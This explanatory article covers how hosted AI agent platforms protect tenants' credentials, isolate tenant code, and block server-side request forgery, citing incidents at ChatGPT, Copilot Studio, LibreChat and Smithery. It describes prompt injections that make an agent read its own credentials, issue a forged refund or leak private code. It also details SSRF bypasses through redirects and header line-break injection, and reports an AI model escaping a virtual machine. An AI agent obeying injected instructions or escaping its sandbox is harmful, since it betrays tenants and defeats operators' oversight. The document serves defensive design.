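This hardly matters when the clinic runs its own program with its own password, since the clinic already knows the password. It matters if the clinic installs someone else's tool, or if the platform keeps all tenants' secrets under one account. In the shared-account case, a tool definition from the clinic could name the bicycle shop's key, even though the key had never reached the model or the sandbox.

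### How Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, originally put everything in one container, an isolated environment where a program runs with its own files. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the container held the session log, the harness (the program that runs the agent loop), the sandbox for code that Claude generated, and the credentials. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

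In the 2026 design, Anthropic separated these parts:

1. The harness left the container. It now calls the sandbox as it would call any other tool, by sending a name and an input and receiving text.
2. OAuth tokens for MCP tools went into a vault, a credential store outside the sandbox.
3. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session's token to find the right credential in the vault, calls the outside service with it and returns the result. The harness never receives the credential.

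Anthropic had other reasons for the change. When a container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could hardly debug a stuck container because it often held user data. With the harness outside the container, the service starts a container only when a session needs it, which cut the median wait for the first piece of output by about 60%.

The service handles Git, the version-control system for source code, differently. It uses a repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, and sets up the connection so that code can later push and pull changes without Claude handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is after that. Git commonly stores a remote repository's address, including any token embedded in it, in a file that local code can read. Another platform copying this pattern would have to avoid storing the token this way to keep it out of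 the sandbox.

Anthropic considered narrow scopes an obvious defence but did not want to rely on them alone, because they depend on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token. Those assumptions become less safe as models improve. For example, a developer might think permission to comment on a software project is harmless, without realising that a comment can start an automated job with much wider access. A more capable model is more likely to discover this.

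This is a good argument against relying only on scope, but it also applies to the proxy. A model that calls the project through a proxy can post the same comment and start the same job. Hiding the token prevents an attacker from using it on another computer or after the session ends, and it lets the platform record or block every use. Within the session, what the agent can do still depends on the token's scope.

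### Placeholders instead of keys

The MCP proxy doesn't help with ordinary programs in the sandbox, which usually read a key from an environment variable. For these programs, Anthropic introduced a method in June 2026 that keeps only a placeholder in the sandbox and adds the real key to the request at the network boundary (*New in Claude Managed Agents*).

Suppose the clinic's code sends appointment reminders through a text-message company. The clinic stores the company's API key in the vault, with a variable name and the company's domain. In the sandbox, the variable contains a meaningless placeholder. The clinic's code puts the placeholder in the request in place of the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key if the request is going to the permitted domain. If injected instructions send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker doesn't get the key.

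According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the proxy can replace the placeholder with the real key in a request's headers, its body or both, and it does both unless the tenant specifies otherwise. Most services need the key only in a header. Replacing the placeholder in the body is risky because the body often contains text that the agent has been working with. For instance, an attacker could get an agent to write the placeholder into a shared note on a permitted service. The proxy would replace it with the real key, and everyone who could read the note could read the key.

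Tenants can also permit every domain instead of a specific list. The sandbox's general network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go, as Anthropic notes in its technical reference. OpenAI's newer Agents API also uses placeholders but requires exact host names for each secret. These names are separate from the list of hosts the sandbox may contact, so a program can download from a site without the proxy ever sending a key there. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's sandboxes.

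Placeholders work only if the program sends the key unchanged. Some services instead require a signature that the program calculates from the key, and a program that has only the placeholder will calculate the wrong signature. For these cases, OpenAI advises developers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the agent a tool that performs the operation.

The clinic's `lookup_appointment` has the same problem. OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only to HTTPS requests, but database software usually communicates over its own protocol and uses the password in a calculation. To keep the password out of the sandbox, the clinic would have to put a small web service in front of the database and have the program call that service.

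The protection also applies only to outgoing traffic. If a program uses a stored secret to request a temporary token, that token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic tells developers to make such exchanges themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

### Sending the token with every request

Developers using OpenAI's Responses API send an MCP tool's access token with each request, so the API doesn't need a vault to store it. The token goes in a separate field from the text for the model, and OpenAI leaves it out of the response object.

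With this arrangement, OpenAI has no lasting store of these tokens for an attacker to steal, but the developer still needs one, along with software to renew expired tokens and a way to keep tokens out of its request logs. A large company may prefer to handle this itself. A bicycle shop would probably do it worse than the platform, so a platform for small businesses has more reason to offer a vault.

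Not storing a copy of the token also does not change what it allows. The Responses API has ready-made connectors for services such as Gmail, although OpenAI has deprecated them for models released after 1 September 2026. The Gmail connector has five tools for searching and reading messages. OpenAI lists `gmail.modify` as the scope for all five, but that scope also lets the holder change and send messages. OpenAI lists the read-only `Mail.Read` for the equivalent Outlook tools and `drive.readonly` for Google Drive, and gives no reason for the difference.

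The Gmail connector has no tool for sending messages, so an injected instruction cannot make it send one. However, its token does permit sending. If the token leaks from the developer's logs, whoever obtains it can call Gmail directly and write to the user's contacts in the user's name. A reviewer who saw that the connector's five tools only read might reasonably conclude that the connection was read-only, and would have to check the token's scope separately to learn that it also allows sending.

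### What a manipulated agent can do with a hidden key

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an outside review by hi120ki, concludes that the design removes the risk of token theft through prompt injection. However, an injected instruction can still get the agent to use the token. If the forged note leads the agent to request the 900-euro refund, the proxy becomes another confused deputy because it attaches the shop's credential as usual.

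A list of permitted domains doesn't always stop an agent from leaking data, because the attacker may use one of the permitted services. If an agent has a GitHub token that can read private code and create public projects, an injected instruction can get it to copy the code into a public project. The list doesn't block this because all of the traffic goes to GitHub, which is permitted. A token that could only read one project would prevent the copying to GitHub, although the agent might still be able to send the code elsewhere with another tool.

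### One store for many tenants' keys

The drawback of a vault is that it puts many valuable credentials in one place. If a platform with a few hundred tenants stores ten keys for each, an attacker who takes over the proxy may get thousands of keys. In 2025, a flaw at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, exposed a single credential that gave control over many customers' servers.

Platforms can divide the credential store by end user. Anthropic gives each end user a separate vault that holds at most 20 credentials, and its API never returns the secret values. The developer specifies which vaults a session may use, which stops one tenant's session from using another's keys as long as the developer attaches the right vaults. If two attached vaults hold a credential for the same MCP server, Anthropic uses the first match, so a session for the clinics' owner could act for the wrong clinic without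 an error. OpenAI lets the developer select a credential explicitly.

Dividing the store helps less if the attacker controls the proxy, because the proxy must be able to fetch every tenant's credentials as their sessions run. Short token lifetimes don't help much either, because a vault that renews OAuth access tokens automatically also holds the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones, and often the client secret needed to use them. The ten-minute limit on the refund token protects the shop if the token turns up in a log, but it does little if a thief takes the credentials the platform uses to request new tokens.

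Revoking credentials after a breach is also slow. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault does not revoke the token at the service that issued it or stop sessions already running. Someone would have to revoke each tenant's credentials separately at each service.

Even so, a vault is probably safer for most tenants than the plaintext files that Trail of Bits found, because specialists can guard and monitor one store more easily than hundreds of small businesses can guard their own. A theft from the vault is unlikely, but it would do more damage than any of the small thefts that are likely when each business stores its own credentials. Limiting a token's scope reduces that damage more than shortening its lifetime does, since the thief can renew a token but normally can't widen its scope.

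Customers may not need to store their most powerful keys in the platform's vault. The bicycle shop keeps its payment key on its own server, so someone who stole the entire vault could request refunds from the shop but could not empty its payment account directly. Any limit that the shop's server places on refunds would still apply.

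## Running a tenant's code on shared machines

Unlike the bicycle shop, the clinic has no server of its own, so the platform runs `lookup_appointment` on machines that also run other tenants' programs. Even if the clinic's database password never reaches the model, another tenant's program might read the patient records while the clinic's program is handling them.

A sandbox is meant to prevent this by separating a program from the rest of the machine. It may have to separate seven things:

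| What the sandbox separates | Possible failure without it |
|---|---|
| Files | Another tenant's program opens a patient list that the clinic's program saved |
| Environment variables | It reads a password that the platform passed to the clinic's program |
| Processes | It stops the clinic's program |
| Memory | It reads patients' names while the clinic's program is using them |
| Kernel | It exploits a flaw in the shared operating system and takes over the machine |
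| Processor time | It runs an endless loop and delays the clinic's answers |
| Network | It contacts the platform's internal services |

Products sold as sandboxes may separate only some of these, so it's worth asking about each one.

Input validation can confirm that a date of birth is a date, but it doesn't limit what the program does next. Code review depends on a person or a scanner deciding that a program is safe, and the program may later load a library that has changed since the review. A sandbox applies the same limits to all code, whether it is sound, faulty or malicious. But it doesn't make the permitted actions correct. The clinic's program is allowed to read the clinic's records, so a sandbox won't stop it from returning the wrong patient's appointment.

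### Cloudera's change

Cloudera's *Secure Tool Execution and Development* describes a move from one shared environment to many separate ones. In Agent Studio, a Cloudera product for building agents, all tools used to run in the same environment, whether Cloudera or a user had written them. That environment had access to the host machine's file paths, temporary directories and inherited environment variables. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so a user's tool could receive a key that the platform had set for its own use. Cloudera lists leaked credentials and data among the risks but doesn't report an incident.

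Each tool now has its own environment with a cleaned set of variables. The tool cannot change system directories, and it can read only from designated project directories. It can write only to its own output directory while a workflow runs. Under the old arrangement, another tool might have been able to open a patient list that the clinic's program had saved in a temporary directory. That should no longer be possible, provided the platform never gives two tenants the same project directory.

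These measures deal with files, variables and processes. On a platform whose tenants are strangers to each other, the kernel is the harder problem.

### What hostile code has to break

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs make system calls to have it open a file, start a process or send data. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who takes it over can reach every tenant there.

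A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share the host's kernel. *TrEnv-X* (2025) points out that one flaw in that kernel can be enough to let an attacker escape a container. A platform can block system calls that programs rarely need, which gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw. However, *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that blocking calls breaks programs that use them, and that a typical 2015 installation of Ubuntu Linux needed 224 system calls.

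Code can also trigger a kernel flaw by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent crashed the kernel by running an ordinary text search over every file it could see. A crash like that stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which adds a second boundary between the containers and the physical machine.

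gVisor inserts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges, and it handles most system calls itself. Someone who breaks out of the container reaches only gVisor's kernel, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, and would need a further flaw to reach the host. gVisor does pass some calls on to the host, which is why *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine. Its practical advantage is that it works on rented servers that cannot run virtual machines of their own.

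Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, creates small virtual machines called microVMs. Each has its own Linux kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate. The design assumes that hostile code may control this inner kernel. To escape, the code must also break either the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines or the virtual machine monitor, which is the program that provides the virtual disk and network. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. AWS also limits the monitor to 24 system calls in case an attacker takes it over.

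*Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B now give each agent its own microVM because they consider containers too weak a boundary between tenants. But Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model with advanced hacking skills escaped from a standard QEMU virtual machine.

The lightest option is to isolate each tenant's code using the programming language's own software. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, can run many programs side by side in isolates, each with separate memory. Hostile code has to break V8 to escape its isolate. Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that V8 has security bugs more often than typical virtual machine software. Their company, Cloudflare, therefore puts a second sandbox around its isolates and installs V8's security patches within hours.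 Programs that share a process are also harder to protect against side-channel attacks, such as those based on timing.

The clinic's program is written in JavaScript, so an isolate could run it. A tool that needs an existing Linux program could not run in one without changes. WebAssembly allows a wider choice of languages, because compilers can translate C, Rust and others into this portable format. Its runtime confines each program to its own block of memory, so an attacker must break the runtime to get out. But *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) found that some runtimes isolate shared resources less well than Docker containers do. A platform that uses a WebAssembly runtime should probably also have the operating system limit processor time and disk use.

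### What the boundary costs

Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, timed a tiny web server from the moment a request went out until the reply came back, with nothing running beforehand. These are medians over 1,000 runs:

| Environment | Time to first reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3.3 ms |
| Hyperlight, a minimal virtual machine | 7.7 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms |
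| gVisor | 161 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms |

Hyperlight, which doesn't start a full operating system, took only about four milliseconds longer than an ordinary process. So most of the second Firecracker takes seems to go to starting Linux and its devices, and little to the hardware boundary. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started, skips most of that work.

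Published start-up times are hard to compare because researchers stop measuring at different points. Agache and colleagues reported 125 ms for Firecracker in 2020, but they measured only until the application's code began to run. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports averages of 94 ms for Firecracker and 17 ms for a WebAssembly runtime on one test function. Cloudflare, which promotes its own isolates, gives round figures of hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes of memory for containers, compared with a few milliseconds and a few megabytes for isolates.

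Firecracker itself adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM, but in practice microVMs use much more memory than containers. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, or 800 microVMs. The tasks differed, so the ratio of four is only a rough guide. MicroVMs use more memory partly because the host and the microVM may each keep a copy of the same file in memory, and because a microVM doesn't automatically give back memory it has finished using.

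DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% in a test by letting microVMs share one copy of common files. Agache and colleagues advise public cloud services against this kind of sharing, because a program can measure how long its reads take and infer what a neighbour has been doing. Sharing makes sense for DeepSeek because it runs its own training jobs. A platform that runs a clinic's code on the same machines as other customers' code should probably pay for the extra memory.

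A server may reach its capacity before it runs out of memory. When Segarra and colleagues replayed recorded cloud traffic and started a new sandbox for every request, one server could handle 43 requests per second with Firecracker and 9 with gVisor. The limit came from competition for the host's other resources. gVisor was using only 151 MiB of memory when it reached its limit, and starting Firecracker from snapshots did not let the server handle more requests per second.

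For many tools, loading software libraries takes longer than setting up the isolation boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that started a container with three Python libraries for data analysis and machine learning on a machine that had no copy of the container's files. Startup took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the libraries. Restoring a snapshot that already had one of the libraries in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A platform that chose containers over microVMs for speed could lose far more time loading libraries than it had saved.

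### The build step and the Smithery flaw

Before the clinic's program can run, the platform may have to build it by fetching libraries, compiling code and packaging the result. Tenants often write the build instructions, so building a program already means running a tenant's commands.

Smithery, the MCP hosting service whose leaked credential came up earlier, built its customers' servers from source code. Each customer specified the folder to build from in a configuration file in their project. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery did not check whether this folder was inside the project. A customer could therefore specify a folder elsewhere on the build machine and use their own build instructions to read its files.

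One of those files held a credential for the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers. The build machine needed the credential only to store finished packages, but it also gave control over the running machines of more than 3,000 applications, most of them customers' servers. GitGuardian confirmed that it could run commands on these machines and see an API key in a request to one server.

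GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The cloud service already separated the running servers with hardware virtualisation, but the credential bypassed that boundary by giving access through the service's own controls, so stronger sandboxes for the servers would not have helped. Checking the folder name closes this route, but a build that runs a tenant's commands next to the platform's files may have others. Each build therefore needs a fresh sandbox that contains only that tenant's project, with the platform's credentials outside it. A separate program can upload the finished package after the build ends.

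Build tools can be awkward to sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor is slower and less compatible with tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Moving builds to an ordinary container for this reason would put the weaker boundary around the step where tenants run the most varied commands. A microVM avoids the compatibility problem because it has a real Linux kernel.

The finished package can also contain secrets left over from the build. DeepSeek uses separate accounts for building environments and running agents in them, and it removes leftover build data before saving an environment, so that agents do not find the answers to their tasks. The platform should likewise remove any password that the clinic's build used to download a private library.

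### A file left in a warm sandbox

Suppose `lookup_appointment` saves the day's appointments in a temporary file and finishes without deleting it. To save time, the platform keeps the sandbox running for the next call. The next program to run in the sandbox can then read the file, even though the sandbox's boundary worked as intended.

Data in memory can also carry over between calls. Agache and colleagues show that in Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' functions, a function that adds one to a counter returns a higher number on each call. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, later calls to a function may by default have access to data from earlier ones. If a platform ran every tenant's code through one such function, the bicycle shop's program might find the clinic's appointments.

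A platform could clean the sandbox after each call. Deleting a temporary file is easy, but the platform would also have to find background processes, altered libraries and data still in memory. A hostile program might deliberately leave a process running to watch the next caller. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* warns that sharing environments leaves this cleanup to developers, and that keeping environments short-lived reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. DeepSeek accepts what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup" for its lightest tasks, but those are short jobs on the company's own platform.

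It is safer to limit who can use the same sandbox:

| One sandbox per | What a later call may find | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Nothing | A new sandbox every time, and no files carried forward |
| Session | Files from the same conversation | Memory in use while the agent waits |
| Tenant | Files about any of the clinic's patients | Few new sandboxes |

In November 2025, AWS added a per-tenant mode to Lambda that never reuses an environment for a different tenant (AWS, 2025). Lambda starts new environments more often in this mode, and AWS charges for each one. All tenants' calls still run with the function's single set of AWS permissions, so a program that can't open another tenant's files may be able to reach that tenant's data in cloud storage.

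A sandbox per session suits agents that build on earlier work, such as one that corrects a spreadsheet over ten steps. The memory can be expensive, since DeepSeek's sandboxes last a median of about 15 minutes and around 90% of them use at most 5% of the processor capacity they request.

A sandbox per call doesn't have to be slow, because a platform can start spare sandboxes in advance and use each one once. The average number of spares it needs is

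spares = new sandboxes per second × seconds to start one.

If a platform receives 1,000 calls a second and each call needs a new microVM that takes 125 ms to start, it needs 125 spare microVMs. Snapshots also help, but a snapshot shared by several tenants must contain no tenant's code or data. Each restored copy needs fresh random values, since two copies might otherwise generate the same secret key.

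`lookup_appointment` needs nothing from earlier calls, so one sandbox per call is the natural choice. A sandbox per tenant would keep the bicycle shop out but could still expose one patient's appointment to another. A sandbox per session prevents this only if each conversation concerns one patient, and a receptionist may deal with thirty in a morning. AWS's per-tenant mode lets the identifier represent an individual end user, but if that user is the receptionist, all thirty patients' files may still end up in the same environment.

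## Calling a web address that a tenant supplied

The bicycle shop supplies a web address rather than code, so the platform has no shop program to sandbox. Calling that address is still risky because the requests leave from the platform's own machines, which can often reach databases and control panels that accept no connections from outside. If a tenant registers the address of one of these internal systems, the platform connects to it and returns the reply to the tenant.

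Calling an address that a tenant supplied exposes the platform to server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server send a request to a place the requester could not reach. SSRF has a similar name to cross-site request forgery, in which, as the university textbook chapter *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026) explains, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend. SSRF instead exploits the server's position in a network. In most web applications it results from a mistake in a minor feature, but calling tenants' addresses is a core function of an agent platform, so engineers can't simply remove the feature.

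A platform that checks only the address a tenant registered will miss addresses that come from the model or from an MCP server. If a tool takes a URL as an argument, the model writes the URL, and an individual draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026 warns that anyone who can influence what the model reads can then influence the request. During sign-in, an MCP server supplies further addresses for the platform to contact, and the Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious server can list internal ones.

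### The metadata service

The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service. A program on a rented cloud machine needs credentials for other services, such as file storage. Writing keys into the program is risky, so cloud companies let each machine fetch its own credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how software on the machine requests temporary credentials from 169.254.169.254. That address is link-local, so only software on the machine can use it.

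On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a single web request to the instance metadata service is enough to get an access token. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* describes the service as unauthenticated and open to every process on the machine. Its main protection is that outsiders can't send it requests, but SSRF gets around this because the request comes from a program on the machine.

To block relayed requests, Azure requires the header `Metadata: true` and rejects any request that carries `X-Forwarded-For`, which proxies commonly add to record the original caller. AWS found that a fixed header stops only attackers who can set the URL but not the headers, and that many SSRF flaws let attackers set both. Since 2019, AWS has offered a version of its metadata service that requires a program to first send a PUT request, a type that websites rarely use, and then include the returned secret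 token in every later request.

AWS reports that this defense protects against the vast majority of SSRF flaws, but a platform for tenant-defined tools may be an exception. If tenants can choose the HTTP method and headers and read the reply, one tool could fetch the secret token and a second could use it, provided both calls come from the same machine.

### The ChatGPT flaw

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a way to reach the metadata service through ChatGPT while building a custom GPT with Actions. The flaw became public in November 2025, after OpenAI had fixed it. As Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, reports, the attack depended on redirects and headers. It combined three features:

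1. The creator of a custom GPT chose the address that OpenAI's servers would call. Krut could register a public server of his own.
2. OpenAI's servers followed redirects, which are replies that send the caller on to another address. Websites use them when a page has moved, but Krut's server could redirect to the metadata service.
3. The creator could name the header that carried an API key, because services expect their keys under different names. A header called `Metadata` with the "key" `true` met Azure's requirement.

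Each of the three features has an ordinary use, and a reviewer who looked at them separately would probably have approved them all. Krut combined them to get an access token for the identity of the machine that made the call. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly. The token could have given an attacker access to the Azure infrastructure that OpenAI used, but SecurityWeek does not report what that identity was allowed to do, so the possible damage is hard to judge.

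### Copilot Studio

More than a year earlier, a similar attack had worked on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The advisory from Tenable (2024), a security company, covers versions before 31 July 2024. In this case the researchers tested what the token gave access to.

Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes a filter that blocked the metadata service's address, the same address written as a single decimal number, and a domain name that resolved to it, but not a redirect from the researchers' own server. The researchers could also set the `Metadata` header to `true`, but Copilot Studio automatically added an `X-Forwarded-For` header, and Azure's metadata service refuses requests that contain one. However, the editor accepted line breaks inside a header's value, and in HTTP a blank line ends the headers. The researchers added blank lines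 after `true`, which pushed `X-Forwarded-For` into the body of the request, where the metadata service ignored it.

The researchers used the token to get keys that gave read and write access to an internal Microsoft database. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own infrastructure, but Copilot Studio was part of that infrastructure, so the researchers also sent their database requests through it.

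Tenable repeated the test from several tenants and found that they shared infrastructure, although no other tenant's data appeared immediately accessible. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical. It is risky for an internal service to admit any caller with the right network address, because a tenant-defined tool's requests may come from such an address.

### LibreChat's four fixes

LibreChat, an open-source program similar to ChatGPT, also lets users define actions from an OpenAPI schema. Its developers needed several attempts to restrict which addresses those actions could call.

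MITRE's *CVE-2025-66201* records the first flaw, in which a user could write a schema that sent requests to addresses only the LibreChat server could reach, such as metadata services. Version 0.8.1-rc2 patched that flaw. But NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail* explains that actions in that version could still call any service by default, including the internal document-search service in the standard installation, without a redirect or malformed header. SBA Research's *LibreChat Server-Side Request Forgery (CVE-2025-69222)*, from the group that found this second flaw, rates its severity at 9.1 out of 10 and names 0.8.2-rc2 as the fixed version. NVD mistakenly lists 0.8.1-rc2, the affected version, as the fix.

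According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31945 Detail*, the next fix checked only the host name in the address, not whether that name resolved to a private IP address, so an attacker could register an innocent-looking name and point it at an internal machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-31943* (2026) reports that the function for recognising private addresses also missed some written in IPv6 format. Version 0.8.3 fixed that.

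### Checking where the request will go

The failures so far suggest an order of checks for a call to the bicycle shop's server:

1. Look up the IP addresses behind the shop's host name.
2. Refuse the call if any of them is private, link-local or loopback (an address by which a machine reaches itself).
3. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without looking up the name again.
4. If the reply is a redirect, go back to step 1 with the new address, or refuse it.
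5. Allow only header names that tools need, and reject values that contain line breaks.
6. Send the request through an outbound proxy, a separate server for traffic leaving the platform, on a network with no route to internal systems.

The simpler check that many developers start with, searching the URL's text for forbidden addresses, fails partly because one address can be written in many ways. The metadata service's address, `169.254.169.254`, can also be written as the single number `2852039166` (169 × 256³ + 254 × 256² + 169 × 256 + 254), and some software accepts either form. In IPv6, it can be written as `::ffff:a9fe:a9fe`. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write this check by hand, because attackers know encodings that hand-written code misses. A well-tested library can convert every version of an address to one standard form before comparing it with the forbidden ranges.

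A domain name causes a different problem because its owner decides which IP address it points to and can change this at any time. In DNS rebinding, an attacker makes the name resolve to a public server when the platform checks it and to an internal one when the platform connects. PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, had this flaw in 2026. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rjvw-7vvw-549v* (2026), PraisonAI validated a webhook's address twice before a job ran, but when the job finished it passed the original host name to the software that sent the request. Another early check would not have helped, because the name could still change afterward. OSV's *CVE-2026-55535* (2026) adds that the validation accepted an address if the name lookup failed.

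Step 3 prevents rebinding by using the same lookup result for the check and the connection. The platform must still verify the server's certificate against the shop's host name, or it could connect to an impostor.

Redirects need the same treatment because each one is a new address from a party the platform doesn't control. An endpoint such as `issue_refund` rarely has a reason to redirect, so refusing all redirects may be the better default. If the platform follows a redirect to a different host, it should not send the shop's credential.

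### Outbound proxies and domain allowlists

The first five steps depend on every part of the platform using the code correctly. Step 6 moves the decision to one place. Model Context Protocol suggests a proxy such as Smokescreen, which blocks internal destinations. If the proxy has a bug, the missing network route should still prevent the connection.

All outbound traffic has to go through the proxy. Microsoft tells developers to bypass proxies when they contact the metadata service, so a program that can ignore its proxy setting may still reach 169.254.169.254 directly. A firewall rule can block that path, and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service has an option that blocks it for ordinary containers. Internal databases should also refuse connections from the proxy's IP addresses, given what happened with Copilot Studio.

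Microsoft has also added a protection on the metadata service's side, which became generally available in November 2025 (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). A trusted program on the machine must sign each request before the service will answer. However, Microsoft says the default settings still leave the service open to all users on the machine. An SSRF request comes from one of the platform's own programs, so it would presumably be signed unless the platform sets a narrower list of permitted programs.

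A domain allowlist names the only domains that tools may call. SBA Research advises LibreChat's administrators to fill in such a list and to specify the protocol and port for each entry. The port matters because one machine may run a website on one port and a database on another. An allowlist works well for a company with its own installation, whose administrator knows which services the agents need. On a shared platform with a few hundred tenants, each tenant will want to add its own domain and can later point it at any address. The list is still useful for limiting where a tenant's data can go, but the platform also needs the address checks to protect its own network.

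### A tenant with a private server

Some tenants legitimately need to use a private address. Suppose the owner of the six clinics keeps a diary server inside the clinics' network, at 10.0.0.5. The platform can't just make an exception for that address, because different networks reuse the same private addresses. On the platform's network, 10.0.0.5 is a different machine, possibly one of the platform's own databases.

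The owner could instead give the diary server a public address and set its firewall to admit only the platform. But every tenant's calls may leave from the same IP addresses. Microsoft's *Improved Guidance for Azure Network Service Tags* (2024) describes this weakness in Azure services that let users control part of a web request. If tenant B's firewall admits such a service, an attacker in tenant A may be able to reach B's resources through it. Likewise, the bicycle shop could register the diary server's address as a tool, and the clinics' firewall would let the call in. Microsoft therefore tells customers to authenticate the traffic in addition to filtering it.

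A tunnel avoids the public address. The owner runs a small program inside the clinics' network, and this program opens a connection outwards to the platform. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* works like this:

1. The agent's call goes to an endpoint that OpenAI hosts, which puts the call in a queue for the clinics' tunnel.
2. The program in the clinics' network, which keeps asking OpenAI for work, collects the call.
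3. It forwards the call to the diary server, whose private address appears only in the program's own settings.
4. It sends the reply back to OpenAI.

The clinics don't have to open their firewall to incoming connections. OpenAI's program can also call ordinary web services on the private network, but only those the customer has listed, and the agent can't choose another host.

Anthropic introduced its own tunnels as a research preview in May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). They include a proxy that runs in the customer's network and by default forwards requests only to private addresses, roughly the reverse of step 2. The traffic crosses Cloudflare's network, but a second layer of encryption prevents Cloudflare from reading the contents. Anthropic warns that someone who stole the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could pose as the customer's proxy and read the requests, including any OAuth tokens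 in them. The tunnel does not authenticate to the diary server, so the server must still require a credential.

The bicycle shop already has a public server, so a tunnel would add work for little benefit. A tunnel is probably the best choice for the clinics, but it gives an agent that reads patients' messages a path to a server that only staff could reach before. The owner should therefore configure the tunnel to reach only the diary server.

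### What comes back

A call to the right server can still return a harmful reply. A faulty or hostile server may send data without end and fill the memory of the worker waiting for it. The platform should count bytes as they arrive and stop reading at a limit, because the length the server declares may be wrong. It should also apply the limit to the decompressed data, since a small compressed reply can expand enormously.

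OpenAI's tunnel accepts at most 10 MiB per request or response. That limit protects the machines, but 10 MiB of English text is around 2.6 million tokens, at about four characters per token. A platform therefore needs a second, much smaller limit on the text it gives the model. A few kilobytes would be enough for `issue_refund`, which only has to confirm a payment.

Error messages can help an attacker map the internal network. In the Copilot Studio test, a direct request to the metadata service produced a general system error, while the redirected request produced error 400, which the researchers took as a sign of progress. A platform can return the same message for every blocked address and keep the details in a log. This will annoy honest tenants who mistype an address, so support staff need access to that log.

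Even a non-malicious server's reply may contain a prompt injection, for instance in a delivery note that a customer wrote. The platform can require replies in a fixed format and pass on only the fields the tool needs, such as a payment reference and a status. It should treat any free text the agent needs as untrusted input.

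## What a signed request proves

The bicycle shop's server has to accept requests from outside, so anyone who finds the address of `issue_refund` can send it an order number and an amount. These addresses turn up in dashboards, configuration files and proxy logs, according to *Webhook security 101*, a guide from Svix, which sells webhook software. Before paying a refund, the server must check that the platform sent the request and meant it for this shop, that nobody has changed the order or the amount, and that the request isn't a copy of an old one.

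The simplest method is to put a fixed secret in a header, but this shows only that the sender knows the secret. Every call includes the secret, so a thief who finds one logged request can ask for any refund until the shop changes the secret. With an HMAC signature, the platform instead sends a code that it computes from the message and a secret it shares with the shop. The request doesn't include the secret, and the code is valid only for that message.

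Requests still need to be signed when they travel over HTTPS, which normally identifies the shop's server to the platform but not the platform to the shop. As Backman, Richer and Sporny explain in *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024), HTTPS also protects only a single connection, and a request may cross several if a gateway in front of the shop's server decrypts it and passes it on. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, but ngrok's *Webhook Security in the Real World* describes the upkeep as overkill for most uses.

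Signatures are also useful on requests from the shop to the platform. If the shop's bank takes an hour to approve a large refund, the shop's server can accept the call at once and send the result later as a new request. The platform then needs to verify which tenant sent the result and which call it answers. An immediate reply doesn't need its own signature as long as the platform trusts the HTTPS connection it opened to the shop.

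### Signing one refund

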